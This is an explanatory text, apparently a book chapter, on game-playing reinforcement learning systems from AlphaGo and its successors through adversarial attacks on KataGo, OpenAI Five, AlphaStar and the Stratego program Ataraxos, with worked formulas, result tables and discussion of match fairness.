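The team first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions it had never seen, its top choice matched the player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier network. The team also trained a much simpler policy for rollouts. It matched the player's move only 24% of the time, but it could choose 1,500 moves in the three milliseconds the network needed for one.

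In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received a result $z$ of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training changed its weights $\rho$ after each game according to the rule

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

Here $p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network assigned to the move it played. After a win, the rule makes every move the network played, including the bad ones, more likely in similar positions, and after a loss it makes them all less likely. This works because good moves turn up more often in won games. The improved policy won more than 80% of its games against the imitation policy.

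The third stage produced a value network, which predicts the winner from a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorized them. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognizing the game rather than evaluating the position. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games with the self-play policy and trained the value network on only one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data, so the network had mostly stopped memorizing.

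### How AlphaGo chose a move

At each position in the tree, AlphaGo's search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have used the move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum under the square root counts the visits to all the moves in that position. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

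Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position and is choosing between two moves. The numbers are invented, and $c$ is 1.

| Move | Average result $Q$ | Policy probability $P$ | Visits $N$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.5 × 10 ÷ 61 = 0.082 | 0.382 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 9 | 0.2 × 10 ÷ 10 = 0.200 | 0.400 |

Move A has done better so far and the policy network gives it a higher probability, but the search tries B because B has had very few visits. It then averages two evaluations of the new position. If the value network gives 0.4 and the rollout ends in a loss (−1), the result is −0.3. B's average drops from 0.20 to 0.15 and its bonus to 0.183, for a total of 0.333, so the next simulation tries A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

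AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy trained to imitate human players than with the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was stronger. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to concentrate on one.

In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), Sarah Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, points out that AlphaGo's parts were fairly standard and that DeepMind's achievement was to combine them at a very large scale with a lot of careful engineering.

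### Tests against other programs and Fan Hui

Even without search, the self-play policy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the best open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations for each move. An earlier network that had learned only from human games had won 11% against Pachi.

With search added, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. With a four-stone handicap, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. A version without rollouts still beat every other program, but the version that combined rollouts with the value network won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of them. Like removing replay memory from DQN, these comparisons test how much a component contributes, so they are better evidence of why AlphaGo worked than any match against a person.

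In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. It ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs but evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

### The match against Lee Sedol

Fan was a 2-dan professional, while Lee held the top rank, 9 dan, and had won 18 international titles. Schaeffer, of the Chinook checkers project, said that the real achievement would come when the program played someone in the "true top echelon". He expected Lee to win, and Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

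AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Some of its moves looked like mistakes because it chose moves to maximize its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty points.

AlphaGo's best-known move was move 37 of the second game, a stone placed on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Almost all the commentators said no human would play there. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later said the move had convinced him AlphaGo was creative.

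DeepMind's engineers estimated that a human player would choose that move one time in 10,000. Dean explains that this number came from the imitation policy, which estimates how likely a strong player is to make each move. The estimate applies to players like those on the KGS server, who were mostly amateurs. Checking it directly would require showing the same position to tens of thousands of people.

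The estimate also doesn't measure how good the move was, since most moves that people almost never play are bad. AlphaGo chose it because of the search. In the formula above, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.01 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.1 after a million. Once the search tries such a move, good results can raise its average and lead to more visits.

It isn't clear that move 37 won the game. An Younggil, a professional who analysed the game, admired the move but called Lee's reply exquisite and thought control changed several times before the endgame. The move is good evidence that AlphaGo could find strong ideas outside normal human play. It became famous partly because people already had an estimate of how unusual it was.

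### What five games can show

AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee was, on its own, fairly weak evidence that it was the better player. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19% chance of winning at least four of the five games. By Elo's formula, the score corresponds to a lead of about 241 points, but if Lee had won one more game, the estimate would have been 70.

In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Later that year it beat Ke Jie, a leading Chinese professional, 3–0.

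Even 60 wins only show how a program does against people trying to win normal games. Lee had five games to look for a weakness, with two hours of thinking time in each, followed by one-minute periods. He couldn't replay a position to see whether AlphaGo would repeat a mistake, or try a thousand strange openings.

The match also couldn't show which part of AlphaGo was responsible for the result. Since the program played Fan, DeepMind had enlarged its networks and trained the value network on games that AlphaGo played using search. DeepMind didn't publish these changes until 2017, so for more than a year other researchers had only a paper about the earlier version.

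### AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It started with random moves and received only the positions of the stones as input, while earlier versions had also used hand-designed features. One network replaced the separate policy and value networks, and AlphaGo Zero used it alone to judge positions, without rollouts.

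The main new idea was to use search as a teacher. For each move of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations and records how often it tried each option. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search spends 800 of its simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 50%. The search looks ahead, so it usually chooses better than the network does alone, and a better network makes the next search stronger. Training reduces the quantity

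$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting the winner, where $z$ is the actual result and $v$ is the prediction. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ match the search's probabilities $\pi$. The third keeps the weights $\theta$ small, which discourages memorization, and $k$ sets its strength.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. They played under the same conditions as the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialized AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

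Judging by DeepMind's own ratings, human knowledge probably held AlphaGo back less than the 100–0 score suggests. The version that beat Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master used human games, hand-made features and rollouts, but it also had the new kind of network and training method, so about three quarters of the improvement came before DeepMind removed the human knowledge. In a separate test, the new network design alone added around 1,200 points.

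AlphaGo Zero's result is impressive because many people would have expected a program to play worse without human games to learn from. DeepMind trained a network with the same architecture to imitate human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard sequences of moves and later came to prefer some that professionals hadn't known. It was slow to learn ladders, which are long zigzag captures that human beginners learn early. DeepMind still built some knowledge of Go into the system: the exact rules, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

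### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It couldn't rely on rotated positions, because chess pawns move in only one direction. It learned each game separately through self-play, and went on to beat the chess engine Stockfish.

AlphaZero needed the rules to work out which position would follow each move, whereas MuZero learned a model of the game. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, another predicts the new list and the reward that follow an action, and a third estimates the value of the position and the best moves. The search can then look ahead without a copy of the real game, which earlier search programs for Atari had needed.

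| System | What DeepMind removed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-made features and rollouts | Beat the version that defeated Lee 100–0, and Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Reliance on the symmetry of the Go board | Learned Go, chess and shogi with one method |
| MuZero (2020) | The need to know the rules while searching | Mastered the same three games and beat the human tester on 51 of 57 Atari games |

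DeepMind's method became more general with each step, but each trained network could still play only the game it had learned. The series is the best evidence from games for Sutton's view that general methods are the most effective in the long run, and much stronger evidence than Deep Blue.

### An attack on KataGo

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learns through self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and many professionals use it to study. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

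Their attacker also learned in the style of AlphaZero, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. At first it would have lost every game, so the team started it against early versions of KataGo. As it began to win, they moved on to stronger versions and then to versions that searched more.

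The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It claimed one corner and left a few hopeless stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree to remove those stones, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the stones stopped KataGo from scoring the area. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed as well, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not use search.

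A sceptic could fairly call the attacker's wins a technicality, because they relied on KataGo passing too early. The team therefore stopped KataGo from passing until it was safe. The attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games, and the team trained a new attacker.

The new attacker exploits a real weakness in KataGo. It builds a group of stones and gets KataGo to surround the group with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

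Researchers measure KataGo's search in visits, which are roughly the number of simulations it runs per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true figure could be from about 58% to 84%, but KataGo clearly couldn't avoid the trap just by searching for longer.

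The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, so a single scale of strength can't rank these players consistently. By Elo's formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo. But KataGo is far stronger than the best professionals, who are far stronger than the amateurs who beat the attacker.

Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and access to KataGo's network made it easier. But a person could learn to exploit the weakness and do so without a computer's help during play. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS that the team didn't run. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage so large that a professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone.

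Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but other people used the same idea to beat several leading programs by hand.

KataGo was vulnerable to this sort of attack despite training through self-play, which seemed likely to help a program find and fix its own mistakes. It rarely created these rings when playing itself, so it had little chance to learn about them. The Atari agent that failed when someone moved the paddle in Breakout had a similar problem, though it was much weaker at its game.

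### Attempts to repair the weakness

Wu responded quickly, and from December 2022 KataGo started a small fraction of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

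In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three kinds of defence by training new attackers against each defended program.

The first was Wu's own method, which by then had been running for much longer and included more kinds of ring. Instead of using a ring, one new attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating a board position stopped KataGo from recapturing. Others used rings again, but in a new shape.

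For the second defence, the team alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. With enough search, the final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers in nearly every game. It still often lost to the last attacker and to a new one not used in the nine rounds.

The third defence tested Wu's suggested explanation. KataGo's network processes the board through small filters, so it might learn to judge a group's safety by local patterns that don't work for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but it was also vulnerable to rings.

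| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| Practice positions, KataGo of December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Practice positions, KataGo of May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 42% at 65,536 visits |
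| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker from outside the rounds | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring with small groups inside | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The figure of 27% comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the outside attacker rarely won when KataGo searched deeply, while the original attacker had beaten an undefended KataGo at the same depth in nearly every game. Protecting the program from any particular attack also took few resources. But each repair covered only the rings KataGo had practised against, whereas a person who has seen the trick once can avoid all of these versions.

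Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never explore certain positions. *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR AI's summary of the work, also mentions the strategic character of Go as a possible cause. The transformer experiment makes Wu's explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it, because the program was weaker than KataGo and a much deeper network might do better.

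The most promising ideas remain untested on Go at this level. One is to train against a large and varied population of opponents. Another is to let the program keep learning during use, so that nobody could keep winning with the same trick. A more efficient way to find attacks might also help, because in the nine-round defence, finding them took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

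There seems to be no published test of a KataGo network from after May 2024. Wu's training of KataGo has continued, and the program now supports transformers, but without new attacks nobody can tell whether the weakness is gone.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

In July 2026 KataGo lost a public match to Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, who started each game with a two-stone advantage. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, did not mention the handicap.

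The advantage was worth about 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. Shin also had five hours per game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that quickly filled part of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. This was an ordinary way to protect a lead, with no sign of the ring trick.

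Shin's win was still a surprise. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网, cites the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo as saying that KataGo had previously dominated professionals who had the same two-stone head start. Shin would probably have lost on equal terms, or if KataGo had been given more time. Yet Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had beaten an earlier KataGo bot while giving it a nine-stone head start, because he knew which positions it misjudged.

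## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: long games with hidden information

A Go player can see every stone and has time to think. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and the game keeps running while they decide what to do.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march constantly from each base towards the other along three paths. Heroes earn gold and experience by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend the gold on items that make them stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other base, usually after about 45 minutes.

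When two enemy heroes disappear from view in Dota 2, they may be collecting gold on the far side of the map or waiting to ambush someone. The other team has to guess which from what the heroes were doing earlier.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play this game. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game. Each time, it had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. There were so many because most actions had several parts. The agent first picked one of about eight kinds of action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell. Many of these also needed a target, which could be one of up to 189 units or a point on a nine-by-nine grid.

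### Inputs and memory

At every decision, each hero received about 16,000 numbers describing what its team could see, such as the position and recent health of each visible unit. When an enemy hero went out of sight, the inputs repeated its last known details.

The agent needs a memory to use information from earlier events. OpenAI used a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each decision to the next. It chose a type called long short-term memory (LSTM), which learns what to keep in this set and what to discard. The LSTM held 84% of the network's 159 million weights.

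Five copies of the network played as a team, each controlling one hero. They had the same weights and almost the same inputs, but separate memories. An extra input identified the hero each copy controlled. Hand-written rules handled some tasks, including choosing which items to buy and controlling the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes.

### Proximal policy optimization

OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When AlphaGo's policy network won a game of self-play, training made all its moves more likely. With 20,000 decisions in a game, this would say very little about any one of them. PPO works with shorter stretches of play:

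1. The agent plays for a while and records each action, along with the probability that its policy gave the action.
2. For each action, the program estimates the advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted. If the predicted future reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 after an action, the action gets credit for the extra 0.10. It also gets a share of later surprises, which shrinks with each further decision.
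3. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.
4. The agent plays on with the new policy, and the process repeats.

The limit is PPO's main idea. The advantages come from games that the old policy played, so they say little about a policy that behaves very differently. PPO therefore maximizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big]$$

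Here $A_t$ is the advantage and $r_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the recorded actions. OpenAI Five used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. The table shows four invented cases.

| Advantage | Old → new probability | Ratio $r_t$ | Contribution to $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
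| +1 | 10% → 11% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| +1 | 10% → 15% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| −1 | 10% → 5% | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| +1 | 10% → 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising a good action's probability above 12% brings no further gain, and neither does lowering a bad action's probability below 8%. In the last row, an update has mistakenly made a good action less likely. The minimum counts this loss in full, so training can still correct it. The limit isn't strict, because updates meant for other actions can still push a probability past 12%.

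Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2. Without clipping it averaged −0.39, worse than random behaviour, because it got a very low score on one task.

A training game of Dota 2 could take two hours, and the policy would have changed many times by the end. OpenAI therefore sent data for training after every 34 seconds of play. In small experiments on early training, using data a few minutes out of date slowed learning considerably, and using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. DQN, by contrast, learned from much older data.

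### Rewards, opponents and planning ahead

OpenAI's reward for Dota 2 gave 5 points for winning, 6 for destroying a barracks in the enemy base and 0.006 for each unit of gold. A hero that died lost 1 point. The program then adjusted these rewards.

OpenAI subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that neither side could gain from something that helped both equally. It also multiplied all rewards except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, so after 30 minutes they counted for about 22% of their original size. Without this change, the agent would have focused on the late game, when heroes are much stronger, and neglected the opening.

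The last adjustment, which OpenAI called team spirit, set how much of their reward the heroes shared. If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the average is 0.2. With a team spirit of 0.3, the hero who earned the point gets 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and each of the others gets 0.06. OpenAI raised the setting from 0.3 to 1, where every hero gets 0.2, so the agents learned to handle their own heroes before they learned to make sacrifices for the team.

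In a small experiment where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written bot consistently, but it needed far more games. The detailed rewards probably saved a lot of computing power and may also have influenced the agent's style of play.

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. Without the older opponents, it might have forgotten how to counter strategies that its latest version didn't use. OpenAI also randomized the health of Roshan, a powerful monster, in each training game. Roshan normally killed any untrained hero that approached, so the agents would have learned to avoid it permanently. With its health randomized, they sometimes beat it and learned that it was worth fighting.

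Dota 2's length also required a different discount factor. With DQN's 0.99, OpenAI Five would have looked only about 13 seconds ahead, since it made 7.5 decisions a second. The team raised this horizon from one minute to 14 over the course of training. When they continued training an already trained agent with different horizons, 6 to 12 minutes produced the best players. This is good evidence that the agent was learning from the distant consequences of its actions and not just winning fights.

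### Surgery on a running experiment

OpenAI noted that Valve updates Dota 2 about every two weeks. The researchers also kept adding inputs and actions, and retraining from scratch after each change would have cost too much. They developed techniques, which they called surgery, to adapt the trained network to each change while preserving its skill.

For example, when they added an input, they set all the weights leading from it to zero, so the enlarged network made exactly the same choices as before. The network could then gradually learn to use the new information during training. They introduced new actions in a gradually growing share of the training games. When they once introduced a new action all at once, the agent used it badly and began to change its whole strategy to suit games in which everyone made the same mistakes.

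Over ten months, OpenAI changed its Dota 2 agent or the training environment more than twenty times without restarting training, using a process it called "surgery". One surgery moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before its match against the world champions.

Afterwards, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Rerun took two months and about a fifth as much computing as OpenAI Five, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of their games. Surgery had saved time while the project was changing, but the patched network ended up weaker than one trained from scratch. Rerun also benefited from the lessons of the first ten months, so its result doesn't mean that OpenAI could have built the system with that little computing from the start.

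### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI had begun with a bot for one-on-one matches. On 11 August 2017, the bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the annual Dota 2 championship. OpenAI said in *Dota 2* (2017), published that day, that the bot had been undefeated against top professionals over the past week.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), published five days later, gives a less flattering account. The professional player Pajkatt had won one of three games against the bot by buying an unusual item early. SumaiL, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to the latest bot but won two of three games against the previous day's version. At the event, visitors played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three ways to beat it. In one, the player got dozens of the bot's creeps to chase them around the map while the player's creeps slowly destroyed the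 bot's tower.

The match was also much simpler than normal Dota 2. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, guessed that the bot could play only one hero, Shadow Fiend, against another Shadow Fiend. It would then need to learn only that hero, and the same policy could control both sides in training.

### From the losses of 2018 to the win over OG

The table lists OpenAI Five's main matches against strong players.

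| Date | Opponent | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators' team | Won 2–1 | Several couriers; the audience chose heroes for the game it lost |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | Lost 1–2 | Several couriers |
| August 2018 | Pain Gaming, at The International | Lost 0–1 | Heroes fixed in advance |
| August 2018 | Chinese Legends, at The International | Lost 0–1 | Heroes fixed in advance |
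| October 2018 | Team Lithium | Won 3–0 | Fixed heroes in two games |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | Won 4–0 | Fixed, chosen or identical heroes |
| February 2019 | Alliance | Won 3–0 | Teams chose heroes |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | Teams chose heroes |

In 2018 OpenAI Five tended to fight in large groups early in the game. When these fights went well, it often won within 25 minutes. When its opponents avoided the fights and collected gold, it had no way to catch up. All four of its losses to professional teams that August lasted at least 38 minutes. Later versions also gathered resources when they were behind.

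The two wins against OG would be weak evidence on their own, because when two equal teams play two games, one of them wins both half the time. But OpenAI Five had also won its previous ten games against professional teams. If all twelve games had been even contests, its chance of winning every one would have been 1 in 4,096.

The biggest remaining restriction was that both teams had to choose from the 17 heroes the agent could play, out of the game's 117. There are 4.9 million ways to draw two teams of five from 17 heroes, and about 22 quadrillion from 117. With so few combinations, OpenAI could estimate the agent's chance of winning with each one and choose heroes by minimax, as a chess program chooses moves. After OG's first choice in the opening game, this estimate rose from 53% to 65%. The estimate came from self-play, so it may not have applied to human opponents, but OG may well have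 been at a disadvantage before the game began.

The small hero pool might not have been essential to the agent's success. In an experiment on early training, using 80 heroes made learning only about 20% slower. OpenAI didn't test whether the slowdown would stay that small up to the level of professional players.

By the match against OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, which is what a machine performing a million billion calculations a second would do in 770 days. This counts only the updates to the network's weights, which made up roughly 30% of the cost. Running the games and choosing the actions accounted for most of the rest. At its largest, the system used 1,536 graphics processors for the updates alone.

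### Four days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena. The system won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%). Opponents gave up in 3,140 of the games it won, some as soon as the heroes had been chosen. Excluding those games, its win rate was still 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams beat OpenAI Five, and one of them won ten games in a row, according to *Leveling the Playing Field*. A team would almost never do this by luck against an opponent that wins 99% of its games, so the players had very likely found a real weakness. The Arena was a better test for such weaknesses than the match against OG, because thousands of people could repeatedly try strange strategies against a program that didn't learn from its losses.

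### AlphaStar and its league

DeepMind was training AlphaStar for StarCraft II in the same period. AlphaStar also had an LSTM and learned partly by playing other agents, but it began by imitating people. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground troops will use aircraft badly and lose the first time it builds them, so reinforcement learning will discourage it from building more. It would have to get thousands of steps right by chance to discover a good aircraft strategy.

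AlphaStar first learned to predict human players' actions in recorded games. This alone put it above 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, it received a penalty for moving too far from this imitation policy. In some games, it also received a reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings.

In a simplified test on one map, an agent with all this help reached an Elo rating of 1,540, while one with no human data reached 149. Human games clearly mattered a lot in that test, but it was much shorter than AlphaStar's full training, so it doesn't rule out that self-play alone could have worked.

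StarCraft's strategies also tend to go in circles, as in rock, paper, scissors. An agent that trains only against itself may learn rock, then paper, then scissors, and then return to rock without getting any better. DeepMind dealt with this by training a league of twelve agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, played against themselves and all the past players in the league, most often those that they found hardest to beat.
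- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The exploiters didn't need to be good all-round players, and the league periodically reset them to the imitation policy so that they would find new tricks. The exploiters resemble the program that beat KataGo, except that DeepMind used them during training. In the simplified test, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

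Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI chips, or 384 chips for the whole league. AlphaStar then played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It reached Grandmaster, the highest rank, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of players. These games are better evidence of general strength than the matches against TLO and MaNa, because AlphaStar faced many opponents who didn't know they were playing it. But the anonymity also kept opponents from studying AlphaStar, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't measure how easily someone could exploit it over repeated games.

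### The dispute over fairness

Players complained that both systems had advantages that no person could have. A person has to click on units one at a time to see their details, while OpenAI Five received all of those details at once. It could also select a target without moving a mouse. A Motherboard article called this "basically cheating" and compared the agent to a team with programmable mice and telepathy.

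The comparison with telepathy has some basis, because the network pooled part of each hero's processed information across the team before every decision. The heroes already received nearly identical inputs, so this pooling probably mattered less than having all five follow the same policy and train together from the start.

OpenAI Five reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for a person in a laboratory test, and suspect that people are slower during a real game. These averages don't reflect that a program, unlike a person, never gets distracted. Mike Cook, an AI researcher and game designer, noticed that despite their near-human reaction time, the agents interrupted spells and combined their abilities in ways that looked impossible for people.

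The main complaint about AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once with inhuman efficiency. The version that won in January 2019 could also see every visible part of the map at the same time, while a human player has to move the camera to see different areas.

*Leveling the Playing Field*, by Rodrigo Canaan and colleagues, lists seven ways in which a match can be unfair. The two sides may differ in what they can see, how they act, how much they have practised, what knowledge others have given them, how much computing power they have, whether they get tired or nervous, and how much they know about the world outside the game. Most of the complaints were about seeing and acting, but the difference in practice time was enormous. At the 180 years of games a day that OpenAI reported in 2018, OpenAI Five's 180 days of training would come to more than 32,000 years. People have the advantage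 in knowledge of the outside world, because they start out knowing that fire is dangerous and coins are worth collecting.

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require an opponent that was practically a human being. They also warn that if researchers had to use raw pixels and a robot hand on the keyboard, they would spend their time on vision and robotics and make little progress on the game itself.

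Both laboratories responded to the criticism. OpenAI dropped most of its special rules before The International in 2018, including the extra couriers, but kept the limit on heroes. According to its change log, it also removed what it called "cheating" observations that August. DeepMind made AlphaStar move a camera for the live match against MaNa, and later limited its actions per minute. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the final version played "under professionally approved conditions".

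Vinyals and colleagues tested how much these limits mattered. Against the strongest built-in bot they used, an agent trained only by imitation won 96% of games when it could see the whole map and 87% when it was limited to the camera view. Allowing AlphaStar fewer actions made it much weaker. Surprisingly, so did allowing it more, perhaps because it then spent its training perfecting small fights and learned fewer strategies.

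How much the unfairness matters depends on the claim being made. The engineer Haomiao Huang defended AlphaStar's use of its advantages, arguing that the research was meant to help with real problems, where speed and precision are welcome. His argument is reasonable if the claim is only that the method can learn to win a very complicated game. But OpenAI wrote that it wanted to study strategic planning, and a team can win many Dota 2 games by fighting better. The experiment with longer horizons is therefore stronger evidence of planning than the victory over OG.

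### Stratego on a small budget

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar made it seem that only a large laboratory could master games with a lot of hidden information. The board game Stratego seemed to confirm this. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's identity usually stays hidden until it fights. A player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways, compared with only 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 Stratego program, cost millions of dollars to train and still lost to most of the top players it met at the 2023 world championship.

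*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system built by researchers at four American universities. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If both players had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been about 1 in 3,900.

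Niemeijer played Ataraxos over three weeks, with $100 for each win, and knew that its strategy wouldn't change, so he had a real opportunity to find a weakness. Vincent de Boer, another former champion, considered this a large handicap for the program, according to *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, AtaraxosAI's archive of all the games. Neither OG nor the players on Battle.net had as much time to study their opponent.

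Ataraxos learned through self-play, and PPO's clipped ratio was one of several limits on its updates. In games with hidden information, self-play can easily cycle through strategies without improving, because the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs. The team limited this cycling by pushing the policy towards randomness. They started training with a strong push and large updates, then reduced both together. If they reduced the push too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but became predictable and stopped learning.

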